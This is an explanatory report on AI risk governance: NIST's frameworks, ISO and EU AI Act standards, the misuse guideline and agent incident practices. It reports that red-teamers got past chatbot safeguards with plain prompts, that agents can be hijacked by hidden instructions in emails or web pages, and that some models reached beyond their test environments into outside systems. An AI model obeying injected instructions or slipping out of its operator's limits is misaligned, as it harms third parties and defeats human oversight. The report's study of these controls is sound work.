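Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking New NIST Guidance on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) counts more than 200 suggested actions in the profile. The hospital would probably concentrate on confabulation, privacy, over-reliance and the vendor's suppliers, and spend little time on nuclear weapons. Some risk categories are harder to test than others. A doctor can usually recognise a false statement about a drug dose, but "human-AI configuration" covers a whole relationship between people and software, so a tester must first decide what would count as a failure.

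In April 2026, NIST published a concept note for another profile, aimed at critical infrastructure operators in energy, water and transport, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *NIST Releases AI Risk Management Concept Note for Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026).

### The red-teaming report that stayed unpublished

In October 2024 a group of volunteers tried using the generative AI profile to test real products. Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that organises AI evaluations, had first held an online qualifying round with NIST's Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme. Any adult living in the US could enter, and 457 people enrolled, according to the organisers' account, *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025). Participants attacked three language models, trying to make a meal planner give harmful food advice, a travel adviser get its facts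 wrong and a film and television guide reveal spoilers.

The 30 highest scorers then met at a cybersecurity conference in Arlington, Virginia. Four model owners had submitted office software built on generative AI, including tools that turn text into video or answer questions about documents. The volunteers worked in two teams. They tried to make the products fail in six categories of risk, then assessed how useful NIST's profile was for this kind of testing.

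They found 139 new ways to get past the systems' safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. That is a large number for a short exercise, but it doesn't measure how serious the failures were, and a failure rate can't be calculated without the number of attempts. Many of the failures apparently took little technical skill to produce. In the blog post *Red Teaming 2*, a participant with a doctorate in the humanities wrote that plain-language prompts could often get around the protections.

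The organisers designed the exercise partly in response to a complaint that popular lists of AI risks are too general for most testing. What counts as harmful depends on where people use a product and on the norms there. Someone looking for failures of "information integrity" in an AI office assistant, for instance, has to decide whether one wrong date in a meeting summary counts. Kennedy and colleagues start from this complaint, and their paper does not report what the volunteers thought of NIST's categories.

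The participants wrote a report on the vulnerabilities and how they had exploited them, but nobody published it. The blogger confirmed this in *unofficial publication* (2025), adding that "it was January 2025", the month Trump succeeded Biden, and that readers could draw their own conclusions. The Decoder also mentions reports of political pressure. WIRED ran a story about the volunteers' work in August 2025.

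NIST's exact role in the Arlington event is a little unclear. The Decoder describes the event as part of ARIA, but the organisers mention only an "undisclosed" government partner. NIST did publish a report on the ARIA pilot. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, describes the procedure for evaluating seven applications from five organisations. The Arlington report would have been more useful for improving the profile, because the volunteers had assessed NIST's risk categories while using them.

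### Does the framework govern anything but process?

The two hospitals illustrate the main criticism of the framework, that it governs how an organisation works but doesn't specify the results. Kroll and colleagues point out that applying such flexible guidance to any particular system takes a lot of interpretation. The search for risks can then become a formality that reassures everyone without making the system safer. They also ask what use a checklist is if an organisation can ignore it without consequences.

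One of their examples is Silicon Valley Bank, whose risk department ran a stress test showing that a rise in interest rates would hurt the bank's bond portfolio. The department responded by changing core assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, the bank sold bonds at a loss, which set off the run that destroyed it. A hospital could do something similar by removing the hardest questions from its test set after a bad result.

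Kroll and colleagues also warn against relying on a person to catch a machine's mistakes. If a chatbot recommends a dangerous combination of medicines, the hospital may blame a nurse for missing it, even if the nurse had neither the time nor the information to check every answer. A nurse who reviews the answers would still formally satisfy the framework's call for human oversight.

This criticism is largely fair, and NIST concedes part of it. NIST warns in the framework that using it will not by itself give an organisation the right incentives. In 2023 NIST also promised to work on measuring whether the framework makes AI more trustworthy. Three years later, Kroll and colleagues still described validating such governance practices as an open research problem. The framework does include some requirements about results, as an organisation should show that its system is valid, reliable and safe.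 But the organisation chooses the evidence, and no outside auditor has to examine it. Companies that want a certificate turn to management-system standards such as ISO's.

Supporters reply that organisations use the framework because it is flexible. In February 2026 the American Bankers Association joined the Business Software Alliance and seven other associations in urging the Commerce Department to keep the framework's core structure. According to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations ask administration to retain AI risk management framework* (2026), they called it a "common language" that works across jurisdictions, and said that companies had invested heavily in implementing it. Trade associations tend to like voluntary rules, so their support is weak evidence that the framework reduces harm, though it is better evidence that their members use it.

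The same month, a partnership led by the Treasury, with executives from more than 100 financial institutions, released a version of the framework for banks, insurers and investment firms, which is also voluntary. Mondaq's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* explains that this version keeps NIST's four functions but expands them into 230 controls. For example, where NIST tells an organisation to examine and document privacy risk, the financial version adds procedures for tracking customers' consent. It also gives examples of "effective evidence" that a firm has put a control in place.

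The financial version is evidence both for and against keeping the framework flexible. The industry would have found it harder to adapt a rigid federal document covering hospitals, banks and car makers alike, but it evidently found 72 general subcategories too vague to use unchanged. Flexibility probably helps the framework spread, but wide adoption cannot show that AI systems have become safer. Showing that would require someone to set limits for particular uses and check whether the systems stay within them.

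### A revision still in progress

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 asks for a different kind of change, listing deletions to make to the framework. The clearest target is the third category of Govern, which tells organisations to prioritise "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility" in managing AI risks. A subcategory of Map also mentions demographic diversity.

The instructions to remove references to misinformation and climate change are harder to match to the text. None of the 72 subcategories contains either term, although one covers the environmental impact of training and running models. Both instructions fit the generative AI profile better, because it has categories for information integrity and environmental impacts, but the plan names only the framework. If NIST reads the plan broadly, it could also weaken the material on fairness and bias, and the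 hospital might then have no prompt to check whether its chatbot works equally well for all its patients.

In August 2026, more than a year after the plan, NIST still described the revised version as in progress. Under NIST's rules, a major revision would be numbered 2.0 and a minor one 1.1, so the version number should give some idea of how much has changed.

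## How do the international and European standards bodies approach the same problem?

Companies that want a certificate for their AI management systems usually turn to ISO/IEC 42001, a standard from ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The European Union has gone further and built standards into the way companies comply with its AI law. Under both approaches, somebody still has to decide how much risk is too much, a decision NIST left to each organisation.

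### The international committee and its documents

ISO and IEC run a joint committee on information technology, called JTC 1. Its subcommittee 42, or SC 42, has worked on AI since 2017. It had published 44 standards by July 2026 and was developing another 48, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal. Many of them deal with vocabulary, data quality or a single technique. Four documents bear most directly on how a company manages risk:

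- ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) sets requirements for an AI management system.
- ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) gives advice on AI risk management, adapted from ISO's general guide to risk.
- ISO/IEC 42005 (2025) gives advice on assessing how an AI system could affect people and society.
- ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) sets requirements for the firms that audit and certify companies against 42001.

An AI company can be certified only under the first. The two advisory documents are closer to NIST's framework because they set no requirements that an auditor could check a company against.

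### What an auditor of 42001 checks

The standard's requirements fill seven clauses. If the vendor of the hospital chatbot wants a certificate, it first decides which products and teams its management system will cover. An auditor then reads the vendor's documents to see whether it is ready, and returns later to interview staff and sample the records.

| Clause | What the auditor might ask to see |
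|---|---|
| 4. Context | A statement of which products and teams the system covers |
| 5. Leadership | An AI policy approved by top management, with named roles |
| 6. Planning | A risk assessment, a plan for treating the risks, and a procedure for assessing effects on patients |
| 7. Support | Evidence that staff have the necessary skills and resources |
| 8. Operation | Proof that the vendor carried out its plans and repeated its assessments after major changes |
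| 9. Performance evaluation | Monitoring results, internal audits and minutes of management reviews |
| 10. Improvement | Records of what went wrong and how the vendor corrected it |

An annex lists 38 controls on matters such as data quality, event logs and information for users. The vendor compares its own controls with the list and writes a "statement of applicability", which justifies each control it includes or leaves out. Two certified vendors may therefore have quite different controls. If the auditor finds a serious gap, the vendor must fix it before getting the certificate. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit every year.

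An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how an organisation manages AI, so the auditor does not test the chatbot itself. If the vendor has decided that missing 2% of emergencies is acceptable, the auditor can check that the vendor measured the rate, that the right people reviewed the result and that somebody acted when the rate went over 2%. A competitor that tolerates 5% could pass the same audit, because the standard sets no maximum. When Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained certification, customers learned that an outsider had examined how the company manages AI, but they could not infer how readily a particular Claude model would help an attacker.

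The value of that examination depends on the auditor, who might know a lot about information security but fail to recognise a badly designed AI test. ISO/IEC 42006 is meant to prevent this by adding requirements for AI expertise to the general rules for certifiers.

### From a law to a standard in Europe

The EU's AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024. Its strictest requirements for AI systems, short of outright bans, apply to "high-risk" ones, such as software for hiring or law enforcement and AI safety components in certain regulated products. A standard acquires legal effect under the act in several steps:

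1. The act sets essential requirements, which state a result without prescribing a technical solution. For example, a high-risk system must be accurate, robust and secure to an "appropriate" level.
2. The European Commission, the EU's executive, asks the European standards bodies to fill in the detail. It made its first request in May 2023 and replaced it in 2025.
3. A joint committee of two of those bodies, CEN and CENELEC, writes the drafts. The committee, JTC 21, dates from June 2021. Commission officials attend its meetings as observers but do not draft or vote.
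4. National standards bodies collect comments on each draft and vote on it, a stage known as the enquiry.
5. The Commission checks the finished standard against the act. If satisfied, it cites the standard in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws.
6. Under Article 40 of the act, a company that follows a cited standard enjoys a "presumption of conformity" with the requirements that the standard covers.

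The last step gives companies a strong reason to use a standard that is formally voluntary. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the presumption shifts the burden of proof, so a public authority has to show that the company broke the law. A company may comply in another way, but then it has to show that it does.

The European Commission asked for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It considered accepting ISO/IEC 42001 for one of them, the quality management system that Article 17 requires, but did not, although this could have saved time. In a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission explained that 42001 and the act differ fundamentally in what they mean by "risk" and in what the management system is for. A company using 42001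 can count a lawsuit or a lost customer among its risks, while the act is concerned with harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

JTC 21 therefore wrote a new standard, EN 18286. The October 2025 draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), defines "quality" as fulfilling regulatory requirements, and a note distinguishes this from the usual ISO concept, which includes what customers expect. Like 42001, the draft covers topics such as management responsibility and staff competence, but it adds a strategy for complying with the act and procedures for reporting serious incidents. One annex matches its clauses to those of 42001, so a company already certified to 42001 does not have to start over.

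### One standard cited, and the others late

EN 18286 was the first AI Act standard to complete the European standards process. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the Commission's citation took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). The presumption it creates covers only Article 17, so a provider that follows it has shown that it has a proper quality management system, but not that its product is accurate or robust. The claim in CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) that "This standard changes everything" is therefore somewhat overstated.

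The standards that deal more directly with the product are further behind.

| Subject | Document | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Cited in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | German enquiry ended on 11 November 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Enquiry began on 7 May 2026; due 27 August 2025 |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Enquiry began on 28 May 2026; due 12 February 2025 |
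| Robustness | No main draft with this title | Not among the main drafts listed in July 2026 |

Catalogue entries for the cybersecurity and logging drafts, iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* (2026) and *prEN 18229-1* (2026), show that one reached its enquiry more than eight months late and the other more than fifteen. Robustness is the hardest to trace. An earlier plan put accuracy and robustness in prEN 18229-2, but that number is now assigned to transparency in Portail Qualité's list. The committee may be covering robustness in one of the many drafts missing from the list.

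Even when finished, the risk management standard will leave companies to make the hardest decision, which is how much risk to accept. The German standards body, DIN, says the draft requires providers to set "objective criteria for risk acceptability" but does not specify acceptable levels. The chatbot's vendor would have to choose a maximum rate of missed emergencies, write it down and justify it, which is stricter than NIST's advice.

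Cybersecurity is better suited to a pass-or-fail judgement. According to DIN's project summary, the draft cybersecurity standard is supposed to supply objective criteria for deciding whether a defence is adequate against attacks such as inputs designed to make a model err. A third European body, ETSI, has already published a separate security standard for AI, including generative AI. Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* (2026) describes the standard's 13 principles, which cover a system's life from design to retirement. The Commission did not request ETSI's standard for the AI Act, and following it gives no presumption of conformity with the act.

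### How the act's deadlines moved

Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to start them only once it had confirmed that standards or other help were available, with fixed dates as a backstop. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) said the Commission's package was not expected to affect JTC 21's work much. The final law dropped the condition and kept the fixed dates. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, a year later than first planned. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline.

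The recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) attribute the postponement both to late standards and guidance and to member states' delays in setting up the authorities and the system for checking products, so faster drafting alone would not have kept the original date.

The Commission attributes the standards' delay to the quality of the drafts. A dozen officials reviewed all of them in February 2025 and found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together and what each should cover. The Commission had made its first request before lawmakers finished the act, so the committee spent its early months working to requirements that could still change. It also had to turn duties about fundamental rights into clauses that a company could follow and an auditor could check, and ordinary product standards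 offer few examples of how to do this.

Under the Commission's checklist for judging a finished standard, the standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, its tests should be reproducible, and its requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not the company's competence or resources. EN 18286 does not fit the last criterion well, because Article 17 itself requires a company to be organised in a certain way. A risk management standard that lets each provider choose its own acceptable level of risk might not meet the first.

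In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC agreed to speed up delayed drafts by letting them be published after a successful enquiry, without the usual second vote. The Commission has said it could issue guidance to fill the gaps. The act also allows it to write its own "common specifications" where standards are missing or deficient, but in February 2026 it had no plans to do so.

### A code for general-purpose models

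None of these standards was written for the models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT or Claude. The act has separate duties for these "general-purpose" models, and the duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, only a year after the act came into force. That was too soon for any committee to finish a standard, so the act provided for codes of practice that companies could use until standards existed. Independent experts drafted the first code with comments from companies, academics and civil society groups, and the Commission published it in July 2025.

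The code's safety and security chapter applies to developers of the most capable models, those that pose what the act calls systemic risk. A developer that signs must assess whether its model could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, assist cyberattacks, manipulate people harmfully or escape human control. It must define levels of risk in advance, say which ones it will not accept, and stop or add safeguards if a model reaches one of those levels. It must also report serious incidents and, with some exceptions, bring in independent evaluators.

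No published standard specifies how to do most of this. A developer can look up how to organise an internal audit, but not how to measure whether a model could evade human control, how hard testers should try to draw out a dangerous ability, or how large a safety margin to leave. SC 42 is developing documents on testing AI, the risks of generative AI and the data to record about incidents. Portail Qualité still listed all three as unfinished in July 2026. The code largely lets developers set the levels of acceptable risk.

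Even the organisational duties in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice need interpreting. Under Commitment 8, developers are to allocate four kinds of responsibility for systemic risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Fifteen months after the code appeared, the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on interpreting that commitment, with a legal analysis, comparisons with other safety-critical industries and a detailed checklist.

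A code also carries less legal weight than a cited standard. Developers can show that they comply by relying on a code that the authorities have assessed as adequate, but this gives them no presumption of conformity. Lawmakers pointed to this limited effect in July 2026 when they removed the Commission's power to approve codes through a formal legal act. Developers did get a usable text within a year, which the standards committees have not managed for high-risk systems.

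### What NIST contributes

NIST staff take part in SC 42 through the American delegation, and NIST and ISO borrow from each other's documents. For instance, NIST adapted the framework's definition of risk from ISO's general guide. It has also published tables that match the framework to 42001 and 23894.

In 2025 it began to try something more direct, a pilot scheme for "zero drafts". A zero draft is a preliminary text that NIST writes, after asking the public for ideas and comments, for a standard that no committee has yet begun. NIST then offers it to a standards body, whose members can adopt, rewrite or reject it through their normal process. The agency proposed four subjects:

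- documentation of AI models and datasets
- methods for testing and evaluating AI
- terms for the parts of an AI system and the people involved with it
- technical ways to reduce the risks of synthetic content, such as deepfakes

NIST started with the first two and put outlines out for comment in 2025. The pilot lets people contribute who don't have the time or money for years of committee meetings. It also gives the United States an advantage, since whoever writes the first text tends to set the terms of the debate. The main SC 42 standards that Portail Qualité lists as published were all finished or well under way before the pilot began. An ISO standard usually takes about three years, so it is too early to say whether zero drafts save time.

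Governments also compare their testing methods directly. The United States convened the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024, with Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping "safety" from its name as the American institute also did.

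The network does not write standards, but it has run joint tests. In the first, in 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes led an evaluation of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. It covered general knowledge, performance in several languages and whether the model invented facts that were not in a document it had been given. A second tested two models in ten languages, including Cantonese and Telugu, to see whether their safeguards worked outside English. In a third, in 2025, members tested AI agents, which can take actions such as running software, for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks.

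The participants mainly wanted to improve their methods, not to rank the models. A standard test method depends on this work, because two laboratories that use different prompts, settings or graders can get different results from the same model. In face recognition, NIST avoids this problem by running every test itself.

### Who sits on the committees

In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that investigates lobbying in Brussels, complained to the European Ombudsman about JTC 21. It argued that a few large companies dominate the work and that the public cannot find out whom the experts represent. It wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients and give the public access to the committee's minutes and working papers.

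The group's legal argument rests on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the court treated harmonised standards, which are written at the Commission's request, as part of EU law. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it found an overriding public interest in letting people read them. The group reasoned that if a standard is law, its drafting should be open too. The Commission replied that a standard has legal effect only once the Official Journal cites it, so drafts and minutes are not law. It added that releasing them could harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests.

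The Commission cited a March 2025 questionnaire showing that more than half of JTC 21's experts were independent or came from civil society organisations, public authorities or academia. It added that the work needs industry's technical knowledge and that companies are the main users of the resulting standards. An organisation for small businesses leads the working group on the quality and risk management standards, trade unions lead a group on inclusiveness, and the consumer body ANEC has experts in every working group.

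The headcount is inconclusive because the Commission holds no official statistics on whom the members represent, and the committee's internal platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert. The questionnaire's results are also on the standards bodies' platform, where reading JTC 21's documents requires a personal login. Equal numbers also don't mean equal influence. A large company can pay several people to attend meetings for years, while the Commission acknowledges that public interest groups struggle with the length of the process and the cost of taking part. EU grants help, but those for the trade unions averaged €366,000 a year and covered their work on all standards, not just AI.

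Some of these decisions may not belong in a standards committee. How to count a hiring program's errors is a technical question, but how much more often the program may wrongly reject women than men is a political one, and expertise in software does not qualify anyone to decide it. The Commission says that it may check whether a standard fulfils the law but may not interfere with its technical content. A limit on unequal error rates would be part of that technical content and would also affect whether the standard fulfils the law.

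Elected lawmakers set the essential requirements, and anyone may comment during the enquiry. After a standard is cited, the European Parliament or a member state can formally object, and the Commission can then withdraw the citation. These checks work better against a standard that contains a plain error than against one that leaves out too much, such as the risk management draft, which sets no acceptable level of risk. The omission spares the committee a political choice but leaves it to the company selling the product, which is even less accountable to the public.

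The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration, according to its *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). Two days later, when EN 18286 had been in the Official Journal for six weeks, the office announced in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) that it had nonetheless asked the Commission for more openness.

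## What has NIST written about misuse, autonomous agents and incidents?

NIST has drafted advice on assessing how people could misuse the most capable models, a task that the EU's code of practice sets without a standard to guide it. NIST has also begun to write about AI agents and what to do when an AI system causes an incident. All of this guidance is voluntary, and much of it is still in draft.

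### Seven objectives for preventing misuse

The institute wrote its guideline on misuse, NIST AI 800-1, to carry out another task from Biden's 2023 order. The first draft, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), came out in July 2024. More than 70 experts sent comments, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025). The institute released the second draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), on 15 January 2025, five days before Trump revoked the order, and took comments until 15 March. In June 2026, NIST's list of the institute's news still showed the second draft and no final version.

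The guideline deals with people who deliberately use a powerful model to cause serious harm. It does not cover accidents, and it mainly addresses the company that first develops the model. Suppose such a company is planning a model that will be good at writing software, and worries that a criminal gang could use it to break into hospitals' computers. The second draft sets out seven objectives:

1. Identify potential misuse. Before training, the company studies how people have used similar models already on the market. It writes a "threat profile" describing the gang, the chain of tasks the gang would have to complete, the tasks the model could help with and the harm that could follow. It then estimates how likely and how serious that harm is.
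2. Plan. The company matches each dangerous ability it expects with safeguards, and decides in advance what to do if they prove too weak.
3. Protect the model from unauthorised access, if necessary. If the company relies on secrecy to prevent misuse and learns that theft has become more likely, it should change or halt development until it has dealt with the risk.
4. Measure the risk. Testers can start with cheap automated tests and move to costlier ones if the results are worrying or unclear. They should get the best performance they can out of the model, and allow for the possibility that the gang would try harder. A red team then tries to reach a set goal despite the safeguards, knowing at least as much about the system as an attacker would.
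5. Mitigate the risk before release. The company adds safeguards, estimates the remaining risk and considers changing or delaying the release. NIST suggests leaving a margin of safety, because attackers go on learning after the tests end.
6. Monitor and respond. After release, the company watches for misuse, pays outsiders who find flaws and promises not to sue researchers who act in good faith.
7. Disclose. The company publishes regular reports on its tests and safeguards, without details that would help attackers.

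NIST lists records a company could keep for every practice under these objectives. As with the risk framework, an outsider could more easily check whether the company had done the work than whether it had done enough.

| Objective | Something an outsider could check | Wording that leaves room for judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Identify | A list of threat profiles, with a risk assessment for each | "adequate coverage" |
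| Plan | Written steps to take if safeguards fall short | "proportionate to model capabilities" |
| Protect | A summary of security measures and the results of attempted break-ins | "sufficient to prevent unauthorized access" |
| Measure | Test methods in enough detail for others to repeat them | "adequately resourced red team" |
| Mitigate | A list of safeguards and the evidence that each one works | "adequately managed" |
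| Monitor | A published policy that protects outside researchers | "if appropriate given the level of risk" |
| Disclose | A public report, updated with each major version | "as appropriate" |

### What changed between the drafts

The first draft came closer to setting a pass mark. It advised a company to identify "a level of misuse risk which the organization considers unacceptable", set a threshold for each threat profile and put the thresholds in writing. The company would still have chosen the thresholds itself, which is difficult to do well, but an auditor could have held it to them. The second draft replaces this practice with one on matching capabilities to "appropriate" mitigations. Under the new practice, the company considers its risk tolerance but does not have to record a threshold.

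Other passages became softer. Under the July 2024 draft, a company that found too much risk was to consider modifying, delaying or canceling a release. The January 2025 version omits cancellation. It also makes the independence of red teams one of several factors to consider, whereas the first draft told companies to rely on teams of independent outside experts.

SIIA, a software trade association, had urged the institute to label practices "aspirational" where it could not yet offer technical guidance. The second draft acknowledges in a footnote that the state of the science may prevent companies from fully achieving some objectives.

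The second draft is more useful in other ways. It adds long appendices on measurement, chemical and biological misuse, and cyberattacks, and describes what cloud providers, app stores and others can do. It also suggests that a company compare its past risk predictions with what happened after similar models were released, which is one of the few items in the guideline that would show whether the company's risk assessments were any good.

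Open-weight models are a difficult case for both drafts because once a developer has published a model's weights, or parameters, anyone can run a copy unmonitored and the developer cannot take it back. The first draft warns of this and advises developers to look for other signs of misuse and use what they learn in deciding on later releases. The second adds the option of a staged release, in which the developer first offers the model through a service it controls and publishes the weights only after seeing how people use it. It also puts "if necessary" after the objective on unauthorised access, an objective that makes little sense for weights anyone can download. Neither draft opposes open release as such.

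The second draft also puts more weight on marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what attackers could already do with other tools. This stops a tester from blaming a model for help the gang could get from a search engine, but it could hide a gradual increase in risk. If ten companies in turn each release a model slightly more helpful than the last, each can truthfully report a small marginal risk, even though the gang ends up far more capable.

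### Security controls and agents

NIST has more experience with controlling what a program may access. Its catalogue of security controls for federal computer systems, SP 800-53, is much older than the current generation of AI. An "overlay" selects controls from the catalogue and adapts them to a particular kind of system, and NIST is writing several for AI. Digital Health Insights reported that the proposed subjects include single agents, such as coding assistants, and groups of agents working together. Another overlay, for AI developers, would draw on the draft misuse guideline, so some of that text may survive even if NIST never finishes the guideline.

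In January 2026 NIST (2026) issued an outline of the overlay for predictive AI, which makes forecasts or classifications. Agents may need an overlay more urgently. When NIST asked the public about agent security early in the year, an agent-specific overlay or profile was among the most frequent requests, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026).

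NIST is also adapting its Cybersecurity Framework for AI, in a document called the Cyber AI Profile. It published a preliminary draft on 16 December 2025 (Covington, *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The draft covers the protection of AI systems, attacks that criminals carry out with AI, and the use of AI in cyber defence. NIST (2026) counted more than 1,400 comments on it. The profile was still a draft in August 2026, when NIST published *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop #1* (Megas, Patrick and Snyder, 2026).

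Some of the profile's advice is easy to check. In *Cyber AI Profiles*, Farmer and Abutouq mention dedicated lines of communication for AI risks, which an organisation either has or lacks. They also report that organisations should revisit their risk assessments more often, which is harder to check without a stated interval.

The AI Agent Standards Initiative, which the institute launched on 17 February 2026, is a programme of work, not a standard. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* divides it into three parts. First, NIST will help industry develop standards for agents and promote American leadership in international standards bodies. Second, it will support open-source protocols, the shared rules that let agents from different companies work with each other and with other software. Third, it will research agents' security and identity,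 including how a computer system can tell which agent it is dealing with and what that agent may do.

The announcement gives wider adoption of agents as a main reason for this work, along with American dominance in the technology. Better security often helps adoption, since few companies will give an agent access to their accounts if a stranger can take it over. The institute had already tested such "hijacking", in which an agent follows malicious instructions hidden in a web page or email. FedScoop's *NIST AI center looks for input on agentic AI security, best practices* reported that the institute had asked for information on how to assess agents' security and whether operators could constrain the environments where agents work.

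### One control, applied to an agent

Least privilege, one of the oldest rules in computer security, means that a user or program should have only the access it needs for its work. SP 800-53 lists it as control AC-6. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, an October 2026 guideline from NIST, NSA and CISA, applies the rule to agents. It says operators should limit an agent's access to information, systems and tools to what is "necessary to perform intended tasks".

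Suppose a hospital uses an agent to rebook appointments when a doctor is ill. The agent has to read and change the doctor's calendar and text patients, but it does not need access to the payroll or permission to install software. The hospital could give the agent its own account with only the permissions it needs, and a credential that expires when the job is done. An inspector could check this without understanding how the model makes decisions, by comparing the permissions with the task and then trying to open the payroll from the agent's account. If the payroll opens, the hospital has failed the check.

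If the agent used a receptionist's login instead, it could open everything the receptionist can, and the logs might not show which of them did what. Many who answered the institute's request therefore wanted agents to have their own identities, with credentials limited to particular tasks.

It is hard to decide what access is "necessary" under the rule. To give urgent patients the first free appointments, the agent has to know who is urgent, which is in the medical records. The hospital could give the agent access to the records or have a nurse write a list of urgent patients. The list fits least privilege better, but a busy hospital may decide that it cannot spare the nurse. Least privilege also does not prevent harm within the agent's permissions, so an agent that is allowed to change the calendar can still cancel every appointment in it.

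### Watching systems after release

Somebody therefore has to notice when a system in use goes wrong. In March, NIST (2026) published NIST AI 800-4, a finished report on this kind of monitoring. The institute held three workshops in 2025, reviewed the published research and sorted the problems it found into gaps, barriers and open questions. RadarFirst's *Why AI Incident Management Must Evolve* lists the report's six categories of monitoring: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts.

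The institute heard repeated calls for more guidance on methods, including field studies and incident monitoring. In a field study, the hospital might watch how patients and nurses use its chatbot over several months. To monitor incidents, it would collect reports of harm and look for patterns. But without agreed methods, nobody could compare one hospital's results with another's.

The report is a research agenda, so it sets no requirements for companies. It is based on workshops, which are a good way to learn what practitioners find difficult but cannot show how often deployed systems fail.

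### Ten practices for incidents in training and testing

The October guideline is more specific and is final as version 1.0. It is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. According to ExecutiveGov, NIST says the guideline carries out part of the AI Action Plan and follows a workshop NIST held in May.

Recent incidents had also made the subject urgent. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed cases in which models reached beyond their test environments, in some cases entering other organisations' systems without permission. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive of the security company Mitiga, counts roughly 30 accounts of incidents disclosed by those three companies and Google between July and October.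 About half of the incidents affected an outside party.

The three agencies call such an event a "control incident". In a control incident, an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the limits its operator has set or the operator's ability to oversee it. An action counts as uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. If the hospital's agent obeys a hidden instruction in an email and forwards patients' details, the hospital has had a cybersecurity incident but not a control incident. If the agent contacts another clinic's booking system on its own initiative, against the hospital's rules, that could be a control incident. The agencies also define a near-miss as an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident but did not.

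The ten practices fall into five phases, which National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) summarises in full:

- Prepare (practices 1 and 2): Operators restrict each agent's access, send any network traffic through a monitored gateway and build a way to stop agents quickly. They should expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses often. They also run drills and bring in outside auditors.
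- Detect (3 and 4): Operators define what each agent may do and monitor both the model and the computers it runs on. They keep agents away from the monitors and logs, and plant "canaries", which raise an alarm if an agent goes out of bounds.
- Respond (5 and 6): Operators shut down the affected agents, pause similar ones, revoke credentials and preserve the evidence. People verify the key facts, and models from a different family provide a cross-check.
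- Recover (7): Operators rebuild from clean copies and confirm that the controls work before restarting. If the incident happened during training, they avoid any fix that could reinforce the behaviour or make it harder to detect next time.
- Report (8, 9 and 10): Operators notify anyone whose systems the agent compromised and make the reports that the law requires. They then share further details voluntarily with the institute and the NSA, and with the public where appropriate.

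An auditor could check several of these practices, for example by trying to reach an unapproved website from the agent's environment or looking for gaps in the time-stamped logs. After an incident, the operator can replay what the agent did and see whether the strengthened controls catch it. This test has a clear result, but a pass shows only that the controls would stop the same thing from happening again.

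Elsewhere the practices leave decisions to the operator. The agencies recommend a strict list of approved network destinations "where possible". The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that senior leaders should allow a training run to start only if they are satisfied with the level of risk. The definition of a control incident depends on which actions count as "significant". Operators are supposed to score incidents by severity, but the agencies have left a common scoring system for future work, so for now two companies could score the same event differently.

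Timing is another weak point. According to The Vanguard USA, the last practice calls for telling the public as early as feasible, but a company could claim to have done that after almost any delay. TechRadar reports that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after one breach. A deadline in days would be easier to enforce, though investigators often need time to work out what happened.

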